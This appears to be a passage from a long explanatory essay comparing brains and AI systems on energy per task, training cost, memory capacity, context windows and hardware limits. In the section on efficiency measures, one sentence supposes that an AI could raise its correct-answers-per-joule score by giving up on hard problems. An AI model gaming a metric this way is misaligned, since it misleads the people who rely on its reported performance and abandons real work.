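The times in the table are break-even points. An agent that uses 79 Wh on a task saves energy if a person would need more than four hours for the same task, counting only the brain's energy use, or more than 47 minutes, counting the whole body's. The whole body is usually the better comparison for figures that include servers and cooling, because a brain can't work without a body.

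The energy used per finished task includes failed attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time, each finished task takes two attempts on average. *AgentStop* (2026) measured about 3 Wh for each programming task that a small local agent failed to solve, about what a human brain uses in nine minutes. Average energy per request also matters more than the energy of a typical request. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding tenth of requests accounted for about 60 percent of the electricity.

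Estimates of the energy an agent needs for a full day's work are rough. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an agent needs about 10 million tokens to do what a person does in eight hours. Hausfather's agents used about 53 Wh per million tokens, so the day's work would take about 530 Wh. That is more than the 160 Wh a person's brain uses in eight hours but less than the 800 Wh the whole body uses. However, the post originally assumed 140 million tokens, which would take about 7,400 Wh, or about nine times what the body uses. Present agents probably use between one and ten times as much energy as a person for the same work, a much smaller gap than the wattage of their chips suggests.

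### The energy cost of learning

Brains have a much clearer advantage in learning. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's energy use, because people learn by moving around and gathering information. A body using 100 watts for 25 years consumes about 22 megawatt-hours (MWh), roughly what it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters. *NeuroAI and Beyond* puts the energy used to train a leading model at about 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), some 2,300 times what a person uses in their first 25 years.

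That figure is plausible. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 10^26 operations for a recent training run of this kind, which would take 28 GWh at Sharma's one trillion operations per joule. Some runs use more. According to Ostrovsky, training the final version of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. An American uses roughly 80 MWh a year, counting heating, transport and industry, so the run would have taken about 320 GWh, nearly 15,000 times a person's 22 MWh. If Ostrovsky's comparison covers only electricity, the total would be closer to 50 GWh.

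Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. If energy use was divided the same way, a model with a 50 GWh final run took at least 200 GWh to develop.

The human total can also include energy used by other people. Teaching adds little, since a teacher with 25 pupils uses only 4 watts per pupil during lessons. Students who fail could add much more. If only one trainee in a hundred reaches the standard a job requires, producing one expert takes 2,200 MWh.

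Evolution is harder to include. *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes the genome as the product of countless "training" trials, which give a child's brain a useful structure before it learns anything, whereas an artificial network usually starts from random weights. Some of what looks like fast learning in children therefore comes from evolution. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it also benefits from human evolution, as well as from schooling. Counting the energy used by evolution only on the human side would be unfair, and counting it on both sides would dwarf all the other energy used. The remaining comparison is between a newborn with its genes and an untrained network with the internet's text, and there the newborn is thousands of times more efficient.

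Copying affects the energy comparison more than any of these additions. Training a thousand doctors takes a thousand times the energy of training one, while copying a trained model takes almost none. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If a model takes 200 GWh to develop and a billion people use it, each person's share is 200 Wh, the energy a human body uses in two hours. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, which is only about twice the usual estimates that leave development out.

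The advantage is smaller for knowledge that only one person or workplace needs. People pick it up as they work, without using extra energy. A model can use notes about a particular job, but it has to process them again or reload them each time it starts work. Retraining it for one user would use energy that could not be spread across other users.

The energy needed for training also affects how an AI could redesign itself. Suppose an AI running on 1,000 watts finds an architecture that needs only 500, but training the new network takes 50 GWh. A single machine would need more than 11,000 years to save that much energy, while a million copies would save it in about four days. Smaller test runs could reduce the energy used in the search, but an AI with only one copy would have little reason to retrain just to save energy.

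### Proposals for a fair unit

*Position* (2026), a paper on the power limits of AI data centres, asks researchers to publish joules per token alongside accuracy and speed, and to disclose how busy the hardware was and how much energy went to cooling and other overheads. This would make results for language models easier to compare, but it wouldn't help compare them with brains, which don't produce tokens. Even among language models, tokens are not equal amounts of work. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they produced put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order for energy use.

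Correct answers per joule is a better measure for a task that both people and machines can do. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used it to test three models at reasoning limits of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens. The highest limit always gave the highest accuracy, but never the most correct answers per joule. An AI could therefore improve on this measure by giving up on hard problems. Yang and Armour avoid this by reporting score and energy separately. They count a model as efficient only if no other model achieves at least the same score with less energy. The same rule would suit the claim about self-improvement, which requires power use to fall with no loss of ability.

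Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two more general measures, both in bits per joule. The first is for learning:

learning efficiency = I(W after; Z | W before) ÷ E

W is the internal state of the system, such as its weights or memories, Z is the structure of the environment it has to learn, and E is the energy it uses. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable contains about another. The top of the fraction is therefore the information about the environment that the system's new state contains beyond what its old state already contained.

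The second measure, for control, is the largest number of bits that a system's actions can reliably transmit to what it later observes, divided by the energy those actions use. A robot that can bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes at will has three bits of control, because 2 × 2 × 2 is 8. If its actions use six joules on average, its efficiency is half a bit per joule.

Language models' environment has no agreed Z, so Takahashi and Hayashi measure how well a model compresses text. They compare two open models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs 2.98 bits per token to encode a test text and the smaller one needs 3.44, so the larger one saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, which works out to about 0.1 bits saved per extra joule. This figure is proportional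 to the length of the text, so 10 billion tokens would give about 1 bit per joule.

Takahashi and Hayashi accept that such numbers have no universal meaning, and list what must stay the same for a comparison to be valid:

- the task and the definition of the environment's structure
- which energy counts, from the chip alone to the whole building, and how much a system uses when idle
- how finely the measurement distinguishes one state or outcome from another
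- the length of each trial, and whether the system's memory is reset between trials
- the speed required, since a system can often save energy by working slowly
- the method for estimating the bits

They also prove that leaving something out of the energy account can make a system look almost infinitely efficient. A system that receives a blank memory can in principle copy information into it while releasing as little heat as one likes, provided it works slowly enough, but the account omits the energy somebody else used to prepare that memory. The same problem arises on a larger scale if a comparison counts the electricity a trained model uses to produce answers but leaves out the energy used to train it.

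Researchers cannot yet apply the learning measure to brains, because nobody can read a person's W before and after a lesson. They can test what the person has learned, but a test reveals only part of what the brain has stored.

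## Long-term storage and working memory

Neuroscientists can estimate how much information a brain's synapses can store, and engineers can do the same for a neural network's parameters. Nobody can read out everything a particular brain has learned. Both groups measure capacity in bits or in bytes, which are eight bits each. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes.

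### How much a synapse can hold

The usual estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses. Most of them sat on spines, which are small knobs on the branches where a neuron receives signals. The volume of a spine's head is a good indicator of the strength of its synapse.

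To find out how precisely the brain sets that volume, Bartol and colleagues looked for places where one neuron's fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have the same history of signals, so any difference in size between them is a measure of the brain's imprecision. The 17 pairs they compared, from three rats, matched so closely that random pairs would do as well only once in 5,000 tries. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 8.3 percent of the average volume. Across the whole sample, the largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of sizes that fit into this range is:

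log(60) ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26

Each distinguishable size is about 17 percent larger than the one before. The factor 1.015 comes from a convention in perception research that counts two sizes as different if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 percent of the time. A choice among 26 sizes carries 4.7 bits of information, because 2^4.7 is about 26. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

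A single pulse can't reveal a synapse's strength this precisely, because synapses often fail to respond. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one pulse in ten would have to average over about 1,300 pulses to reach the precision they observed. At one pulse per second, this would take 22 minutes.

Later work has mostly lowered the estimate. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spines from the same block of tissue into non-overlapping bins and found 24 sizes, equivalent to between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. Their method is less sensitive to outliers than the 2015 method. Adding one unusually large spine from an older study would raise the 2015 count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new count only from 24 to 25.

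Other parts of the brain seem to store less per synapse. In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018) applied the 2015 method to a neighbouring part of the hippocampus and found only 6.5 distinguishable synapse sizes, or 2.7 bits. Half an hour after electrical stimulation that strengthens synapses, they found 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* uses the newer method and reports 5 sizes and 2 bits for the same region before stimulation.

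Even 2.7 bits may be an overestimate. In the unstimulated tissue, paired synapses differed in size as much as randomly chosen ones did, so there was no sign that their shared history had shaped their sizes. The formula also gives 2.7 bits for the random pairs, because it counts distinguishable sizes whether or not learning produced them.

The outer layer of the brain may be different again. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses between neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. In 160 cases, one neuron connected to another through exactly two synapses. The sizes fitted a model in which every synapse is in either a small or a large state, plus continuous variation. The two synapses in a pair were usually in the same state, but the rest of the variation didn't match, and the researchers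 suspect that much of it is random fluctuation. If they are right, learning sets only about one bit per synapse in these cells. They call the argument tentative, and the pattern disappeared when they included synapses from neurons of unknown type.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per synapse | With 10^14 synapses | With 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 TB | 590 TB |
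| Samavat and colleagues, lower figure | 4.1 | 51 TB | 510 TB |
| Bromer and colleagues, before stimulation | 2.7 | 34 TB | 340 TB |
| Two-state synapses, as in Dorkenwald and colleagues | 1 | 13 TB | 130 TB |

All these figures extrapolate to the whole human brain from tiny samples of rat brain or from one cell type in a mouse. The tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses matters more than the dispute over bits per synapse.

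### What people remember

Counting synapse sizes gives an upper limit on storage. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes this limit, which only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach, from what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve. The retrievable amount can be much smaller. In a Hopfield network, a classic mathematical model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other, recall breaks down once the number of stored patterns exceeds about 14 percent of the number of neurons. Each pattern contains one bit per neuron, so the network can recall only about 0.14 bits per connection. At that rate, a human brain could recall between 1.8 and 18 TB.

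Finer gradations of synaptic strength don't necessarily improve memory. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated how much a model neuron can remember when its synapses have only a few possible strengths and new memories overwrite old ones. With realistic numbers of synapses, the neuron remembered about as much as one with continuously variable synapses.

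In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, the physicist behind the Landauer limit) estimated the size of human memory from people's performance rather than from synapses. He based some estimates on the rates at which people take in information and lose it from very long-term memory, and others on how much information a person needs to do tasks that depend on memory. The results were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which is 470,000 to 4.7 million times less than the ceiling of 59 to 590 TB. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store its memories. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an online essay, argues for Landauer's approach because the brain is highly redundant and a synapse doesn't necessarily contribute to memory just because it exists.

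People act slowly, which makes the low number easier to believe. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that tasks as different as typing and memory tests involve only about 10 bits per second of information that affects the result. Over 80 years of 16-hour days, this comes to 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or about 2 GB. A person who spent every waking hour answering questions could not demonstrate more knowledge than that, though the brain may also hold a good deal of information that is never tested.

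The brain may also discard most of what it takes in. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) gives three reasons: storage is limited, a larger memory takes longer to search, and most experiences are never useful again. It also notes that some memory researchers find it plausible that the brain keeps everything, and that limited capacity alone is not enough to rule this out.

Some published figures are far higher than the synaptic ceiling, usually because they measure something else. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates the storage needed to map every human synapse. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so recording which two neurons a synapse joins takes about 73, or 15 times as much as recording its strength. Part of this wiring may be memory, since the brain grows new synapses as it learns. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity*,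 the choice of where to grow a synapse can store up to the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible places, so a choice among 1,000 places could add about 10 bits.

Ma and Guo put the brain's capacity at 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, more than 12,000 times the highest figure in the table. That would require about 60,000 bits for each of 10^15 synapses. They assume that small groups of neurons store memories as repeating patterns of electrical activity, and they base the number on a theory of how many such patterns are possible. The theory allows infinitely many patterns unless there is a limit on how precisely the timing of pulses matters, so the result depends heavily on that limit. The estimate also rests on simulations of fewer than 1,000 neurons at a time, not on measurements of memory, and is a poor basis for judging what a machine would need.

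### How much a parameter can hold

Storage is easier to measure in artificial networks, because researchers can choose what a network learns and count the bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They picked each person's details at random, so a model could not guess them. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so each person adds about 48 bits, not counting the name.

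Models of many shapes and sizes learned about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. A model with 100 million parameters can therefore learn the details of roughly four million people. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

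Junk in the training text also reduces how many facts a model stores. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as many of these facts as they did without the junk. Adding a special marker to the useful text raised this to half as many, because the models learned to prioritize that text.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on meaningless sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. They measured how much a model had memorised by how many fewer bits were needed to describe the data with the model than without it. They then trained models of the same size on more and more data until this number stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 36,000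 sequences.

The models stored an average of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised this only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then started to learn general patterns that let them predict new text.

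The two results differ at least partly because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could use to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues counted anything that helped reproduce a fixed string. In another set-up, with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter. Learning methods may also leave some capacity unused, so all these numbers are lower bounds on what a parameter could hold.

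### Shrinking a model without losing facts

A self-improving AI would benefit from getting more out of each parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether people have managed this for factual knowledge, using 1,400 questions that range from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

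Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. For reasoning, by contrast, Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, scores would have risen about ten times as fast as the small, statistically insignificant increase that Li measured. The two differ because a network can replace many worked examples with one general method, but it can't work out the year a particular club was founded. Even if it can narrow the year down to the last five centuries, it still has to store about 9 bits.

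The result limits how much more efficient an AI could become by redesigning its software. A better architecture could shrink the part of a network used for reasoning, but shrinking the part that stores facts would lose some of them. The AI could run a smaller network if it moved facts to a database and looked them up, as people do with books, although a skilled thinker probably needs many facts immediately available.

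Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but not storage. Li found that a model's total number of parameters predicted its knowledge better than the number it used for each token.

### A trillion parameters and a brain's worth of chips

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can memorise 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 GB. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 250 GB of facts. The synaptic ceiling of 59 to 590 TB is 130 to 1,300 times as large as 450 GB, but 450 GB is still 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of how much a person remembers.

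Both comparisons are accurate, but the first compares what a model can learn with the most a brain might be able to store. The most a model could store is the size of its file, which is 2 TB if each parameter takes 16 bits. The brain's estimated capacity is 30 to 300 times that. The comparison with Landauer's figure is fairer because both figures are based on what the system can reproduce, although a person picks up knowledge in passing and a model needs many repetitions.

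Olin-Ammentorp found that the most memory on any of 170 AI accelerators was 288 GB. Storing 4.7 bits for each of the brain's synapses would take about 200 to 2,000 accelerators of that capacity. If each drew 2,500 watts, which is a Rubin chip's share of the power at its site, together they would draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts.

Slower storage is far more compact. A single 122 TB solid-state drive, which draws about 25 watts at most, could hold the low estimate of 59 TB twice, but reading 59 TB once would take more than two hours. A machine that had to use all of this information at once would need fast memory, and moving the data to the processor would add to its energy use.

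An AI needs a brain's worth of storage only if it has to copy the brain synapse by synapse. Models with a few terabytes of parameters or less already do expert work in mathematics and programming, so not all advanced thought requires storage on the scale of the synaptic ceiling. That much storage could still matter for skills that current models lack, such as learning continuously over a lifetime.

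### The human limit of about four chunks

Working memory is the information a person holds in mind briefly while using it. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, an online psychology text, gives the example of multiplying 24 by 17 without paper. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, a number the psychologist George Miller made famous in 1956, but they do this partly by silently rehearsing the digits and grouping them.

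In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping the items they had to remember. In some, people repeated a word aloud while trying to remember a list. In others, the items appeared too briefly to be grouped, or people learned only afterwards that they had to recall them. People could typically hold three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person already knows as a unit. For example, someone who recognises the FBI and CIA can remember the letters F, B, I, C, I and A as two chunks instead of six.

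Visual tests give a similar number. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel (1997) showed people a set of coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then, about a second later, another set that was either identical or had one square in a different colour. People almost always noticed the change with up to three squares, and did steadily worse from four upwards. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think working memory has a fixed number of slots, and others think people spread a limited resource more thinly as the number of items grows.

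Practice makes the chunks larger but doesn't seem to add more of them. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson and colleagues, a student raised his digit span from 7 to 79 over about 20 months, mainly by treating groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

The limit on working memory is tiny when measured in bits. If each chunk is one of 100,000 things that a person knows, four chunks carry about 66 bits. Chunks are useful because they draw on long-term memory. For example, one chunk can remind a chess player of everything they know about an opening.

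### Attention and the stored keys and values

A language model's counterpart to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Most models use this text through attention, a procedure that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model has many layers, or stages of processing, each with several attention heads that run in parallel.

In each head, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it can be found by, and the value what it passes on. To process a new token, the head multiplies the numbers in its query by the matching numbers in a stored key and adds up the results, which gives a score for how relevant the stored token is. It does this for every token in the window, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

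weight of token i = exp(score i ÷ √d) ÷ (sum of exp(score ÷ √d) over all tokens)

output = sum of (weight of token i × value of token i)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after division by √d, the first gets 79 percent of the weight and the others about 11 percent each. Because the weights grow exponentially with the scores, a highly relevant token can stand out among thousands of irrelevant ones.

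The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them instead of calculating them again. They take up this much memory:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes:

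2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes per token

At this rate, a context of a million tokens would take 328 GB, which is more than a single 288 GB accelerator can hold and more than twice the 140 GB that the model's parameters occupy. At two tokens per word, the text is about half a million words, which fit in 3 MB. The working memory is therefore about 100,000 times as large as the text it represents.

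Engineers have already considerably reduced the memory needed for keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the memory to an eighth. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed summary and reconstructs the keys and values from it. The summary takes 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of what Llama needs. Memory use still grows with every token, and so does the work per token, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

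### Memories of a fixed size

Linear attention avoids this growth by leaving out the exponential. Without it, the order of the arithmetic no longer matters. Instead of comparing a query with every stored key, the model can combine all the keys and values in advance:

memory = sum of (key × value) over all earlier tokens

output = query × memory

In the first line, the model multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value. With a head size of 128, this produces a table of 128 by 128 numbers, and each new token adds to the same table. In a network of Llama's dimensions, with 8 heads in each of 80 layers, the tables would take 21 megabytes, as much as ordinary attention needs for 64 tokens. At a million tokens, ordinary attention would need more than 15,000 times as much memory as the tables. With the tables, the work per token also no longer increases with the length of the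 text.

The drawback is that memories interfere with each other. If two keys overlap by 30 percent, looking up the first returns its value plus 30 percent of the second key's value. A table of this size can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, so a long text inevitably causes interference. Newer designs reduce the interference by letting old entries fade, or by subtracting whatever the table already holds under a key before writing a new value there. The model then has to discard information before it is clear what will be needed, the same difficulty that *Graceful forgetting* describes for human memory.

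Exact recall suffers most when a model's memory has a fixed size. *Repeat After Me* (Samy Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can't copy texts beyond a certain length, while a small network with ordinary attention can copy extremely long ones. In the paper's experiments, models with ordinary attention were also much better at tasks such as finding a number in a phone book.

Many recent models therefore combine linear and ordinary attention. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has three linear layers for every ordinary one and needs up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values. A 75 percent saving would cut Llama's 328 GB to 82 GB. Further savings are probably possible, since the 21 megabytes that a purely linear version uses are already seven times the size of the text. Some researchers have used AI systems to work on designs of this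 type.

### How well models use a long context

A model may accept a million tokens without using them well. In early tests, the model had to find one odd sentence hidden in a long document. This soon became easy because the question and the sentence shared words. *NoLiMa* (2025), a test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes these shared words. For example, the model might have to work out which character has been to Dresden when the text mentions only that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in that city. With 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half as well as with short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent.

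Long inputs can worsen a language model's performance even when it finds the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues lengthened maths, programming and question-answering tasks with irrelevant material. Performance fell by 14 to 85 percent, even when the models could repeat the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when the padding was blank space, so distraction by other content can't be the whole explanation.

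Newer models are much better at this. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results on a test in which the model has to reproduce its answer to a particular one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. With a million tokens of text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months earlier. The weaknesses found in 2025 were therefore not fixed limits of attention, though finding one of eight passages is easier than reasoning about all of them.

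A model's million-token context window and a person's four chunks of working memory measure different abilities. A context window resembles an open book that the reader can search very quickly. A person who has just finished a long novel can't quote page 300 but remembers the plot, because reading has changed their synapses. A model's parameters stay the same while it reads, and what it has learned from the text disappears when the window is cleared, unless the system saves it somewhere. People need so little working memory partly because they move information into long-term memory as they go.

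AI agents can do something similar by writing notes to a file and looking them up later. In Llama 3 70B, a context window of 32,000 tokens would take about 10 GB of memory, compared with 328 GB for a million tokens. Half a million words of notes would add only 3 MB, but the agent would lose anything it didn't write down.

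## Speed, size and wiring as limits on growth

The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Chips run at about a billion cycles per second, and signals travel along their wires at roughly half the speed of light. Computers are about a million times faster in both respects. They can also grow by adding racks, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These advantages can make a machine more powerful, but most of them require more energy, so they give less support to the claim that it could run on 12 watts.

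Because the two speed gaps are about equal, signals in a brain and a computer cover similar distances in one time step. *Brain Efficiency* puts this distance at about 10 centimetres for both, roughly the size of a brain. In a much larger brain with the same fibres, signals between distant parts would take longer. A computer could be much larger than a brain without longer delays, since a signal at half the speed of light travels 150 kilometres in the millisecond that a nerve pulse needs to cross 10 centimetres. Distance still slows a computer relative to its clock speed, as crossing a 300-metre data centre takes two microseconds, or 2,000 clock cycles.

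### What keeps brains small

The birth canal limits how large a baby's head can be. The brain more than triples in size after birth, but the adult skull limits any further growth. The body also has to supply the brain with energy, and the brain already uses about 20 of the body's 100 watts. A brain that used ten times as much power would need twice what the whole body uses now.

Blood carries away most of the heat. About 0.7 litres of it flow through the brain each minute, and the brain's 20 watts warm it by half a degree. At 200 watts, the same flow would warm by nearly five degrees, which would probably be fatal. Cannell overstates the danger when he calculates that even 10 watts would boil the blood if the brain had no active cooling, because he assumes a surface of 0.01 square metres, about a fifth that of a sphere with the brain's volume.

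Some animals have larger brains than people. By Cannell's figures, elephants have about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as people, and long-finned pilot whales have nearly twice as many neurons in the outer layer of the brain as people do. Adding neurons is evidently not enough to produce human intelligence.

### Large and slow, or small and fast

Cannell thinks the brain is slow because running faster takes more power. A chip built like a brain would use about 10 watts at 1,000 steps per second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. The brain's low voltage doesn't explain its slowness, since he estimates that digital circuits at that voltage could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons.

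For a machine that has to read its whole memory at every step, the trade-off is:

power = (bits of memory) × (full reads per second) × (energy to move one bit)

Suppose the machine has 10 watts for moving data and each bit takes 3 picojoules to move. It can then move about 3.3 × 10^12 bits per second, enough to read 417 GB once a second, 4.2 GB a hundred times a second, or 417 bytes a billion times a second. Using less energy per bit would raise all three amounts, but with the same 10 watts, a larger memory would still have to be read less often.

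Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is the better choice, because a learning machine has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime and that the brain's synapses hold about the same amount, which he thinks is probably no coincidence. The match is weak evidence for his argument, because the brain may not need nearly that much storage. Landauer's estimate of what people actually remember is a million times smaller.

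The trade-off also applies only when power is fixed. A machine with a thousand times the brain's power could have both a brain-sized memory and a much higher speed, if it kept its memory beside its processors. Cannell concludes that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. That artificial brain could still be far faster than a biological one.

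A small language model can already run very fast. Taalas, a Canadian startup, has built a chip with the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fixed in its circuits. In a test for heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip produced almost 16,000 tokens per second, compared with about 230 on an NVIDIA H200. At two tokens per word, that is 8,000 words per second, or 2,400 to 3,200 times as fast as a person who speaks 150 to 200 words a minute. The model is far weaker than the leading ones, which is consistent with the trade-off between memory size and speed.

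### Moving 10^15 bits

Cannell's main example is a GPU system that imitates a brain-sized network. The weights take up 10^15 bits and have to travel about 3 centimetres, or 3 × 10^7 nanometres, from memory to the processors. He assumes that moving one bit by one nanometre takes 10^-19 joules, so reading all the weights once takes:

10^15 × 10^-19 × (3 × 10^7) = 3,000 joules

At 100 passes per second, the system needs 300 kilowatts just to move its weights, which is 15,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain. A brain leaves each weight at its synapse and moves only the neurons' outputs. Cannell estimates that it has about 10,000 times as many connections as neurons, so moving only the outputs, with the same energy per bit and over the same distance, would take about 30 watts. A real brain needs less because few of its neurons fire 100 times a second.

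The result depends heavily on assuming that the system reads every weight on every pass. A synapse receives a signal only about 0.7 times a second, so a machine that fetched only the weights it needed would move about 140 times less data and use roughly 2 kilowatts. In practice it would use more, because memory chips deliver data in blocks that would include unneeded weights.

The size of the network matters just as much. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters has 1/250 as many bits as Cannell's brain-sized network, so reading it 100 times a second would take 1.2 kilowatts. Batching lets copies of a network share each read, so it helps only if many copies run at once. With 1,000 copies, the brain-sized network would use 300 watts per copy.

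Cannell's assumptions about distance and wires imply 3 picojoules per bit, which is about right or somewhat low for real memory. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured the memory of three H200s at 248 watts while it delivered 4.52 trillion bytes per second. That is 6.9 picojoules per bit, including standby power. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, cite a lower figure, 3.44 picojoules, for the same type of memory. They also report that about 74 percent of the energy goes to moving data inside the stack of memory chips, so placing the stack closer to the processor would save only part of the energy.

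Several newer memory designs address this problem. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for HBM4, the latest high-bandwidth memory, and for a type of flash memory with about ten times the capacity. Adiletta and colleagues propose much smaller memory stacks with shorter internal wires. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives figures for memory bonded directly on top of the processor.

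| Memory | Capacity | Full reads per second | Picojoules per bit | Power for Cannell's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash, one stack | 512 GB | 3 | up to 6.1 | up to 610 kW |
| H200 memory, as measured | 141 GB | 32 | 6.9 | 690 kW |
| HBM4, one stack | 48 GB | 34 | 3.05 | 305 kW |
| Proposed small stack | 0.77 GB | about 340 | 1.45 | 145 kW |
| Memory bonded to the processor | varies | varies | 0.66 to 0.88 | 66 to 88 kW |

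The first four rows show the trade-off between size and speed. About 2,600 HBM4 stacks could hold 10^15 bits, but they could read all of them only 34 times a second. Reaching 100 times a second would take about 7,600 stacks, and two-thirds of their capacity would go unused. Even with the memory in the last row, the example uses more than 3,000 times as much power as a brain, so better memory alone doesn't bring the power down to a brain's level for a network of this size that reads every weight on every pass.

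### Keeping the weights in place

A chip can also store each weight beside the circuit that uses it, as a brain does. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the potential energy savings by running a model with 1.7 billion parameters for one user on an NVIDIA B300. The GPU used 994 millijoules per token, but the arithmetic alone needs only 0.89 millijoules. The rest went mainly to moving data and to the layers of software and programmable circuits that let a GPU run any model.

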